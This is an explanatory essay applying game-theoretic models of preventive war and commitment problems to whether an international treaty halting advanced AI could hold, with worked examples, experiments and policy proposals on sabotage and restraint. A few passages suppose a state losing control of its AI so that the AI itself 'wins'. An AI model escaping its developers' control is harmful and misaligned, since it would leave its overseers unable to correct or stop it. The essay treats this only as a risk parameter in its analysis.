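Better information can prevent wars caused by hidden information, but not wars caused by a coming shift in power. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. Over that year the British government grew more certain about what Hitler wanted, and more certain that it would rather fight than grant it, whereas in the usual models of hidden information Britain fights because it doesn't know how much he wants and offers too little. Inspections that showed two governments exactly how capable each other's AI was would likewise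 not save a treaty if they revealed that one side would soon be far ahead.

### When a declining state attacks

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 each year, such as territory or influence. Every year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything permanently. The rising state would win with probability *p₁* this year and with a higher probability *p₂* in every later year. War costs the declining state a one-off amount *c*, and δ is the discount factor.

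If the declining state attacks now, it expects

(1 − *p₁*)/(1 − δ) − *c*.

If it waits, the rising state will use its new strength from next year on. It will demand the largest share that the declining state would still accept instead of fighting, which is *p₂* + *c*(1 − δ). The most generous thing the rising state can do in the meantime is hand over the whole of this year's stake. Waiting is then worth

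1 + δ(1 − *p₂* − *c*(1 − δ))/(1 − δ).

Attacking is better than waiting if

δ*p₂* − *p₁* > *c*(1 − δ)².

With a discount factor of 0.9, the stake is worth 10 in total, and the right-hand side is *c*/100. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.35, the left-hand side is 0.015, so the declining state attacks if war would cost it less than 1.5.

If the chance goes from 0.3 to 0.8 instead, the declining state attacks if war would cost it less than 6, which is more than half of the whole stake of 10. An attack is worth 7 − *c*. Waiting is worth at least the 1 that the declining state receives this year, because the rising state can take everything from next year on but no more than that. The formula gives a threshold of 42, but it doesn't apply here because, once *c* is above 2, it implies that the rising state demands more than the entire stake.

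| Rising state's chance of winning next year | Cost of war to the declining state | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 6 | 5.95 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 5 | 5.05 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, both states would prefer a permanent division of 0.3 and 0.7 to war. If each state loses 1 by fighting, the division gives them 3 and 7, while war gives them 2 and 6. But next year the rising state could demand 0.9 instead of 0.3, and the declining state would have to agree. Both states can foresee this, so the rising state's promise to stay at 0.3 is not credible.

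The declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peacetime terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be invaded. Fearon reads the 1991 Gulf War this way. Nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States, but control of more of the world's oil would have given Iraq a lot of leverage.

The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would have to moderate its demands, and the declining state would have no need to attack now. But next year the declining state will be weak and will prefer the worse terms to fighting.

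Before the First World War, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, and both they and the Austrians expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Still, he doesn't think the fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia, so the fear mainly made them more willing to gamble.

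### What each side can lock in

In Fearon's model, the rising state makes every offer and so keeps the whole surplus after it becomes stronger. A different bargaining rule might give the declining state better terms and no reason to attack. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) identifies a condition under which no bargaining rule can keep the peace.

State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. Let *M₁*(*t*) and *M₂*(*t*) be the amounts that each could secure from time *t* onward, whatever the other did. Let *B* be the total value of the stake, which is 10 in the example.

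State 2 has to get at least *M₂*(*t*), or it will use its power now. State 1 can give it all of this year's stake. From next year on, state 1 will be able to secure *M₁*(*t* + 1) for itself, so it can't credibly promise to leave state 2 more than *B* − *M₁*(*t* + 1). Adding this year's stake to the discounted value of that promise gives *B* − δ*M₁*(*t* + 1). If this is less than *M₂*(*t*), state 2 will not accept. Rearranging, peace fails when

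δ*M₁*(*t* + 1) − *M₁*(*t*) > *B* − [*M₁*(*t*) + *M₂*(*t*)].

The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising state can lock in, and the right-hand side is the surplus from a deal. So peace fails when the rising state's power grows by more in one period than the two states would save by agreeing.

The condition is easier to use when written as *M₂*(*t*) + δ*M₁*(*t* + 1) > *B*. Here *M₂*(*t*) is what the declining state can claim today, and δ*M₁*(*t* + 1) is what the rising state can claim next year, discounted to today. If the two claims add up to more than *B*, the total available, no treaty can satisfy both states.

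Suppose again that fighting would subtract 1 from each state's payoff. The declining state can lock in 6 today. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 0.8, it can lock in 7 next year, worth 6.3 today. The two amounts total 12.3, which is more than the 10 available. If its chance rises only to 0.35, it can lock in 2.5 next year, worth 2.25 today, and the total is 8.25.

The small shift therefore leads to war when the rising state makes all the offers, but a different way of bargaining could prevent the war. Peace fails when the cost of war to each side is below the value in the table.

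| Rising state's chance goes from 0.3 to | If the rising state makes every offer | Under any bargaining rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2.2 |

For small shifts in power, the bargaining rules matter a lot, as they did when the two sides were only dividing the surplus. A declining state that expects a fair share of the surplus later has much less reason to attack. For large shifts, the bargaining rules matter only if war is expensive.

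### First strikes and dangerous concessions

An advantage to attacking first can also defeat a deal both sides prefer, even if neither state is growing stronger. In the $100 example, suppose the side that attacks first wins 75 percent of the time. Attacking first is then worth $75 − $20 = $55. Each side would need at least $55 to hold back, or $110 in total, but there is only $100 to share. Powell treats this as another power shift because a state that keeps talking gives the other side the chance to attack first, which makes its own position weaker.

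The treaty that collapsed when a year's secret progress became too valuable failed for the same reason.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme ideas about the benefits of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. More often, the advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals, so that a misjudgement that would otherwise have done little harm leads to war.

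Power can also shift because of the deal itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. Concessions that invite further demands need not lead to war, however. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell examines, the two sides never fight as long as each concession changes the balance only a little. The weaker side gives way step by step, always on terms worth exactly as much to it as war. The two sides may fight when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance a lot. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a concession would have to shift the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to cause one.

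### Locking in a share without a war

The general condition can apply without armed conflict. Powell derived it from models of quite different conflicts. In one, a rich elite launches a coup during an economic crisis because the poor majority can promise low taxes now but will have no reason to keep them low after the crisis. In another, rebels keep fighting while the government is weak because any power-sharing agreement would last only until the government recovered.

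In the mildest case, a political party that rarely wins office may tie its policies up in rigid procedures so that its opponents can't undo them. The procedures make the policies work less well, but the party accepts this to help them survive. Some evidence for this comes from American states, where fiscal conservatives have been more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when they were politically weak and expected to lose control of the legislature.

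With AI, a state could try to lock in its position by sabotaging its rival's data centres, or by dashing for a decisive capability before its rival does. Suppose a dash today would be worth 5 to the declining state, after allowing for its cost and the chance of failure. If the declining state does nothing, a dash next year will be worth 7 to the rising state, which is equivalent to 6.3 today. These values add up to 11.3, more than the 10 at stake, so a treaty that forbids both dashes can't last.

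Fear of AI makes the treaty easier to keep, just as a high cost of war would. If both governments came to believe that a dash carried a serious risk of catastrophe, and each therefore valued it at 2 less, the total would fall to 3 + 4.5 = 7.5.

In Fearon's model, war settles the dispute by assumption, because the winner takes everything forever. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) criticises the theory for never explaining how fighting would solve the problem that caused it. Sabotage usually delays a rival without settling the dispute, so a state that bombs a data centre may face the same rival with a new data centre two years later.

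A temporary delay can still be worthwhile if it takes few resources. In one example, the declining state gets 0.7 of the stake each year for as long as it stays ahead, and one act of sabotage a year, which uses up 0.2, is enough to keep it there. That leaves it with 0.5 a year, or 5 in total. This is less than the 6 it would get from a war after losses of 1, but far more than the 1.9 it could get by waiting for the large shift. Sabotage also avoids the risks of a war, so some governments might well prefer it. A treaty may therefore have to withstand the temptation to use low-resource sabotage as well as the temptation to go to war.

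Leaders may also want to secure their own hold on office. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that leaves the country worse off if winning it would improve the faction's chances of staying in office. The faction would accept a peaceful settlement if its domestic opponents could commit to compensating it afterwards, but they can't be held to that promise either. A government that expected to lose the next election might favor a dash for advanced AI for similar reasons.

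### Can a slow shift be enough?

Most of these models focus on large, sudden changes. The political scientist Colin Krainin has shown that a slower shift can also lead to war if it persists.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes up by 0.1 a year for five years, from 0.3 to 0.8, and war again costs each side 1. The declining state can lock in 6 by fighting today. Next year the rising state will be able to lock in 3, which is worth 2.7 today. The two claims add up to 8.7, less than the 10 at stake. The total stays below 10 in every later year too, so a government that looked only one year ahead would see no problem.

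But in five years the rising state will be able to secure 7, which is worth 4.1 today. That and the declining state's 6 add up to 10.1. Even if the declining state received the entire stake for the next five years, it would get slightly less than it could by attacking now.

A slow enough rise removes the problem. If the same change took ten years, the two claims would never add up to more than about 8.7. The declining state would have many years of good terms first, and it would care less about what came after. In this example, a treaty is possible if the change takes ten years but not if it takes five, so the outcome depends heavily on how far ahead governments look and how fast they expect power to shift.

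### Laboratory tests

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing play a two-stage version of the game for money. In each stage, the rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens, and fighting cost each player 5. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage and 30 percent in the second.

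An early fight was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so the theory predicts that the declining player will always attack immediately. The experimenters then changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the game | Predicted attacks in the first stage | Actual attacks |
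|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Always | 57% |
| Declining player's early chance of winning is 70% | Never | 41% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Never | 44% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | Always | 29% |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | Always | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Never | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | Always | 72% |

Every difference the theory predicts appeared in the expected direction. Declining players attacked less when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could make a binding promise and when fighting was expensive. They also ignored rising players' nonbinding announcements about their second offer, as people should if they understand the commitment problem.

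The sizes of the effects are far from those predicted, though. A binding promise should have ended the attacks, but it reduced the attack rate by only 12 percentage points. Part of the reason is that in 42 percent of cases, rising players promised less than the 11 tokens the other player could expect from fighting. Even when they promised enough, the other player attacked about a third of the time.

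Chatting cut attacks almost in half, although in theory it should have made no difference. Many pairs agreed on an equal split, either 10 tokens followed by none or 5 in each stage. The second arrangement works only if the rising player keeps a promise after becoming the stronger one, and many students were evidently willing to rely on that. This is mildly encouraging for diplomacy, but a student who kept that promise gave up only a few tokens, while a government might have to give up a lasting advantage over its main rival.

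The cost of fighting had the clearest effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, declining players attacked only 8 percent of the time. If people respond to the danger of an AI race in the same way, agreement on how dangerous the race is could help a treaty more than cleverly designed terms.

In earlier experiments, the political scientist Kai Quek compared commitment problems with private information. Quek found that a commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but hiding information from the players made no significant difference once power was shifting. Together, the two studies give fair support to the idea that shifting power makes deals harder to keep, but much less to the idea that it makes them impossible.

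### What the models assume

In all of these models, nobody can enforce an agreement. In practice, a government that breaks its word may still face consequences at home or in its other negotiations. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these consequences could make some promises partly binding.

The models also limit how much one side can hand over at once. When the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 0.8 and each side loses 1 by fighting, the declining state needs 6 to stay at peace but can get only 1.9. A transfer of 4.1 in advance would close the gap, and the rising state would gladly make it because it would end up with 4, compared with 2 from a war. But the transfer is worth more than four years of the entire stake, and it would have to take a form that the rising state couldn't seize back once it was stronger.

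States have sometimes done something like this by handing over sources of power. In the older European system, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets this custom of compensation as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. A rising state can even have reason to limit its own strength, because this may prevent an attack.

Most of these models leave out the cost of staying prepared, which makes peace look cheaper than it is. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that paying for a deterrent against the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this expense as a separate reason for war that requires no shift in power, since a state may attack because removing a threat once is cheaper than guarding against it forever. A halt on AI that needed decades of inspections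 and constant readiness to respond would carry a similar ongoing cost.

In these models, neither state can speed up or stop the shift in power. Powell admits that the general condition doesn't explain where the shift comes from, and he suspects that ordinary economic growth changes the military balance too slowly to cause wars in this way. AI might change it faster. But unlike the rising state in these models, governments have some control over how fast they develop AI.

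## Are the power shifts AI could cause large and fast enough to defeat a treaty?

They could be, if advanced AI gave one state near-total control over its rivals within a few years. In Powell's model, a treaty fails if what the declining state could lock in by acting now, plus the present value of what the rising state could lock in later, exceeds the total at stake (10 in the example). AI could affect four parts of this calculation, though the evidence on each is thin: the rising state's chance of winning (0.3 at the start of the example), how quickly that chance rises, the losses from acting against a rival, and the value of winning.

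### The case for a large and fast shift

The usual reason to expect a sudden shift is that AI can speed up AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a loop in which better AI helps engineers build the next generation, which helps them even more. The same could happen in chip design and manufacturing. They think the loop has arguably started, since engineers already rely heavily on AI agents that write code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, might then lead quickly to superintelligence.

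Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought that once AI outperformed humans at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years. These are only opinions, and they concern technology in general, not how much power one state would gain over another.

But a small lead could become a large one. If capability doubles every year, a state that is six months ahead always has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the leader's next doubling will take 12 months, its AI is 1.25 times as capable as the follower's today. It will be twice as capable in 18 months and seven times as capable in 23 months, although the follower will still be only six months behind. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would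 slow this growth at some point, and the follower could then close much of the gap.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a state get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. AI might provide this advantage through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or influence operations, though Patell and Guest stress that this may not be technically possible.

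If it is possible, the rising state's chance of winning a war might reach 0.95. When war costs each side 1, a rise to 0.8 rules out a treaty if it takes five years or less, and a rise to 0.95 does so if it takes seven years or less.

### Is a pause irrational if someone can win for good?

Agreements between rivals often last because each side would lose more from the end of cooperation than it could gain by cheating once. The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that this can't work for superintelligence, because the first state to build it would win permanently and no longer need its rival's cooperation.

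States can cooperate in a game that is sure to end eventually, as long as they don't know when. The essay's claim that cooperation requires some chance of the game going on forever is therefore too strong. In the earlier treaty example, the states could keep their agreement if a secret year of development was worth no more than 23. If there were also a 10 percent chance each year that an outsider would win and leave both with nothing, that limit would fall to about 13.5, making the treaty more fragile but still possible.

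The essay's better point is that a state could deliberately end the game. Suppose the treaty gives the leader 60 and the follower 40, and a year of secret cheating is normally worth 5. Cheating also brings some chance of winning everything, worth 100. The follower gains by cheating if that chance is above 22 percent, and the leader if it is above 32 percent. So the chance of a permanent win can break a treaty, but only if a single year of secret cheating makes that win fairly likely.

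The essay tries to avoid estimating that chance by comparing regrets. A state's regret is the difference between what it got and what it could have got with hindsight. A state that complies risks its rival taking control forever, while one that cheats risks only a limited punishment. The essay concludes that cheating is the safer choice, however dangerous superintelligence may be.

A reader objected in the comments that the winner may be the AI itself. In the example, suppose the leader would have kept the treaty, but the follower cheats, loses control of its AI and ends up with −*D*. The follower's regret is then 40 + *D*, while its largest possible regret from complying is 100, the whole prize. If *D* is more than 60, complying with the pause has the smaller worst-case regret, so it is the better choice under the essay's own method. The essay's author replied that a rival could still disguise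 cheating as safety research.

### How much could a winner take?

Fearon, who wrote *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that AI would shift power this far. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. His main argument is that even a superintelligence probably couldn't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

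To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed without a realistic test beforehand, so Fearon doubts even a very capable AI could estimate the odds reliably. The rival could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs across the border or send them by sea.

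Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States but is still very hard to invade. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so a weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome.

In the model, this caps the rising state's chance of winning. If the cap is 0.5 and each side loses 1 from an attack, the two claims total 9.6, so a treaty is possible even if the whole shift takes a single year.

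The argument is convincing about invasion, but states also bargain over things that nuclear weapons protect less well. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in cyberwarfare could also greatly strengthen a state's conventional operations, at least for a while. Nuclear weapons do even less to protect a country's share of world trade.

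Power may also shift more slowly than AI improves. Fearon points out that turning a brilliant weapon design into factories and trained units takes thousands of small decisions that people disagree about. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise concludes in the center's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. But a cyberattack doesn't need a factory, so some kinds of power could shift much faster than others.

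### How well can governments judge the shift?

Governments will act on the power shift they expect, which may differ greatly from the real one. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. CNAS adds that there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which China launched a crash AI programme, participants found they had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true before they could respond.

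Uncertainty about how much power will shift can help a treaty. Suppose the declining state thinks its rival's chance of winning will either jump to 0.8 or creep up to 0.35, and an attack reduces each side's payoff by 1. A treaty is possible as long as the declining state puts the probability of the big jump below about 43 percent.

Uncertainty can also prevent a deal when power isn't shifting. If two states are bargaining over 10 units and each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, each will want at least 6 after subtracting the costs of fighting, so their demands exceed the total. For reasons like this, Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Powell's model supports the opposite conclusion, because a fast shift can cause a war even when both sides see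 it coming.

A declining state might also not mind falling behind. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy.

### Could the winner lose control of its own AI?

Winning is worth less to a state that might lose control of its AI. After a jump to 0.8, the rising state could lock in 7, which is enough to defeat a treaty. If it believed it had at least a 32 percent chance of losing control and ending up with nothing, its claim would shrink enough to make a treaty possible. Only the rising state's own estimate of this risk matters, because that state would be tempted to break the deal.

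Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe won't stop a race that is already under way. A catastrophe would harm both states, whichever one caused it, so a state that expects its rival to deploy dangerous AI faces the same disaster whether it waits or moves first. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it races for the chance of control.

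But a state can ignore the risk of disaster when deciding whether to race only if joining would not raise that risk. In Gan's simulations, a second racer raises it greatly, so survival matters a lot to the decision.

A treaty also changes the comparison, because a state that holds back can expect its rival to do the same. Tan describes an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly concludes that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the decision before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already racing. The earlier model seems the better guide to a treaty, provided each side can see that the other has stopped.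 Tan also finds that sharing the winner's prize can remove the incentive to deploy too early, and a treaty could provide for such sharing.

### What would it cost to act against a rival?

A missile strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a major war. Mueller lists less risky methods, including cyberattacks, covert sabotage and assassinations. Threats of retaliation do little to deter a state that expects to stay anonymous, although an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much.

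American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. CNAS wants American officials to rehearse how and when they might act to keep China from building AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that ordinary bombs can destroy data centres. In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

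In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They found that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

Powell's model suggests a possible reason. A state with AGI could probably attack at low cost. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of winning today at a cost of 0.5, and its rival will catch up next year. If an attack would cost the rival 1, the two states' claims total 12.1, and no treaty can satisfy both. Now suppose that two states are evenly matched today, and one expects the other to have a 90 percent chance of winning next year. The state about to fall behind has no AGI, so an attack would cost it 3. The claims then total 9.2, and a treaty is possible.

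### What do low and high numbers imply?

The table combines these inputs in two illustrative sets of numbers, which are not estimates. The rising state's chance of winning starts at 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9 a year.

| | Low set | High set |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state's chance of winning after the shift | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Time the shift takes | 3 years | 1 year |
| Cost of an attack to each side | 2 | 0.5 |
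| Chance that the winner loses control of its AI | 20% | 0% |
| What the declining state can lock in today | 5 | 6.5 |
| What the rising state can lock in later, in today's value | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Total, compared with a stake of 10 | 6.5 | 14.6 |

A treaty is possible with the low set of inputs, but no treaty can last with the high set. Replacing any one input with its value from the other set doesn't change either result.

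The size of the shift matters most. If the rising state's chance of winning reaches only 0.5, one more low value from the table makes a treaty possible. If it reaches 0.95, a treaty requires all three of the others: a slower shift, a more costly attack and a real chance that the winner loses control.

Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons therefore matters more here than forecasts of how fast AI will improve. If he is right, a treaty could still be possible even if AI advances extremely fast. But a government that doesn't believe him may act as if the high set were true.

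### Can a rising state promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. They divide the options into costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. Costly signals either reveal what the government wants or ensure it would lose something by breaking its word. Foreclosure guarantees would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate its rivals later. Their practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and changing how the government approves military uses of AI.

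A public promise might work if breaking it would damage a government's reputation enough. After a jump to 0.8, if each side would lose 1 from an attack, the rising state would have to lose about 2.6, or a quarter of everything at stake, from breaking its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties are nearly that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments would have little power left to punish the United States.

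Intentions can change as well. A rival might believe the current president but still worry about the next one, or about how holding overwhelming power would change anyone.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage or would want to abuse it. The numbers support this, since a penalty of about 0.6 is enough if the declining state sees only a 50 percent chance of the jump to 0.8. A promise of restraint can therefore help when a rival is unsure, but it is weakest when the rival is sure it is about to lose. Foreclosure guarantees would be more reliable, though some of the strongest ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

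### Could the threat of sabotage prevent the shift?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats instead, arguing that great powers will forcibly stop any rival that races for superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, states would use cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage its attempt at superintelligence has little reason to make one.

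In Powell's model, the ability to sabotage a rival makes a treaty harder by letting the declining state act now at a smaller loss. But it also makes a treaty easier by reducing what the rising state can expect to lock in later. In the example with a jump to 0.8, a treaty becomes possible if sabotage would prevent the jump at least 57 percent of the time and the declining state's claim today stays at 6.

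According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a system is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing, and states could improve both abilities. The precedents it cites include cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so these precedents don't show that sabotage can stop a determined state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some merit in deterrence by mutual sabotage, because it would slow both sides down. Their main objection is the risk of military escalation. Deterrence also requires both governments to understand the situation in the same way. And if AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

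Others would make AI projects harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to deter attacks by making its AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the example, if better protection cut what the declining state could lock in today from 6 to less than 3.7, a treaty would be possible even with the jump to 0.8. But if a state broke the treaty, the same protection would make it harder for its rival to stop the dash.

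## Does a treaty that limits AI itself remove the problem?

A treaty that limits AI can remove the problem if each side can check that the other is complying and the limits stay in place. In models of preventive war, power shifts no matter what the states agree to, so they can bargain only over how to divide the stake afterwards. A halt treaty instead limits the AI that would cause the shift. But most proposals treat the halt as temporary, and power may start to shift again when it ends.

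### Trading away the source of power

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state that wants to avoid a war doesn't agree to rise less. Its promise to use next year's power gently isn't credible, but it can give up weapons or close a programme today, which will make it weaker next year.

Chadefaux starts with a model in which the states can't do this. They divide a stake worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and then the game ends. The rising state makes the offers, and its chance of winning a war goes from *p₁* to *p₂*. The declining state attacks at once if

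*p₂* > (1 + δ)*p₁*/δ + (1 − δ)*c*/δ,

where *c* is what war would cost it and δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, *p₁* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, it attacks when *p₂* is above 0.64.

In the second version, the states also bargain over the resources that decide who would win a war. War then never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. The proof uses an offer similar to a halt, in which the rising state proposes to keep the current balance of power and divide this year's stake according to that balance.

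Suppose the rising state's chance would otherwise jump from 0.3 to 0.8, and war costs each side 0.1. The table shows what each outcome is worth today.

| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| Most the declining state can get if power shifts | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| Power stays frozen | 1.24 | 0.66 |

The declining state attacks if it expects the shift, but accepts the freeze. The rising state would prefer the shift but can't get it without a war, so it offers the freeze.

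The rising state doesn't always have to give up all of its growth. In the longer example, where the stake is worth 10 and war costs each side 1, it can keep the peace by holding its chance of winning to at most 0.34 if it makes every offer, or at most 0.54 if the declining state would receive the whole surplus from later deals.

States have made bargains like this. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets when the American navy was about to overtake the British one. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept his country's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record suggests, because a state that quietly holds back leaves no treaty.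 That is plausible, but the lack of records also makes the theory hard to test.

Some obstacles to these bargains also apply to AI. A state that limits its power to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all the others, and in a three-state version of the model this can cause a war. Governments also face opposition at home. In 1930 a gunman shot the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after Japan signed a second naval agreement that many on the right considered a betrayal.

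A bigger problem is that the model assumes each state can see what the other has given up, and that the game ends before either can rebuild it.

### Concessions in small steps

Chadefaux's basic model separates the things that states enjoy from the things that make them powerful. AI chips are both, since a country can use them to run its hospitals or to train a more dangerous AI model. The model closest to this case is in Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, in which a weaker state gives way step by step. Two states divide territory every year, and the more a state holds this year, the better its chance of winning a war next year. One state always makes the offer, and the other accepts it or fights.

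Suppose the two states are dividing chips instead, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of them. The state that receives the offers will give up a share *c*(1 − δ)² of the chips each year. With a war cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is one percentage point. If chips had no effect on power, it would give up ten points at once and nothing afterwards. It gives up less at a time here because each concession weakens it in later talks, but it never goes to war over a single point. If it began with 70 percent of the chips, it would lose them all in 70 years without a war.

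This result depends on how strongly chips affect power. If an extra percentage point of chips adds only half a point to the chance of winning, the division settles at 70 to 30 in favour of the state that makes the offers, from almost any starting point. If it adds two points, small differences grow. If the state making the offers starts with 41 percent, it ends up with everything, but if it starts with 39 percent, it ends up with about 10 percent. So if a small advantage in computing power produces a large advantage in AI, two states could avoid war and still keep renegotiating the treaty in favour of the stronger one.

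In Fearon's model, states avoid war if they can make concessions as small as they like and if a small concession changes the chance of winning only slightly. Chadefaux later showed that they also need to be about equally patient. A declining state that cares about the future wants a large concession now to protect itself, and a rising state that cares mainly about the present won't make it. Chadefaux guesses that autocrats are more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. China and the United States would fit that description if power were shifting toward the United States, but nobody can measure a government's patience directly.

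The condition about small changes is harder to meet. Fearon's example of a sudden change is a river that protects both countries until one of them gets a foothold on the far bank. In AI, the equivalent might be a model that can do AI research without human help.

Suppose a state has 30 percent of the chips but an even chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 4 to it and keeping 30 percent forever is worth 3, so it would rather fight. One more percent of the chips would satisfy it for now. But if the extra chips also let it train the research model and raised its chance of winning to 70 percent, the other state would get 2.5 by conceding and 4 by fighting, so it would refuse and go to war. The other state would concede only if doing so raised its rival's chance of winning to no more than about 53 percent. Negotiators can adjust a limit on training in tiny steps, but even a tiny step might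 change capability a lot.

### When a state can arm in secret

The remaining assumption is that each side can see what the other is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine what happens without it. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm, and not from economic growth that it can't control. In their model, the states move in this order:

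1. One state decides whether to arm. Under a halt treaty, this would be a member deciding whether to start a secret training programme.
2. Its rival looks for evidence. Inspectors and spies may find the programme or miss it.
3. The rival decides whether to attack, for instance by sabotaging data centres, without always knowing whether there is a programme.
4. If it doesn't attack, any programme succeeds. Power shifts, and the two states bargain again on the new terms.

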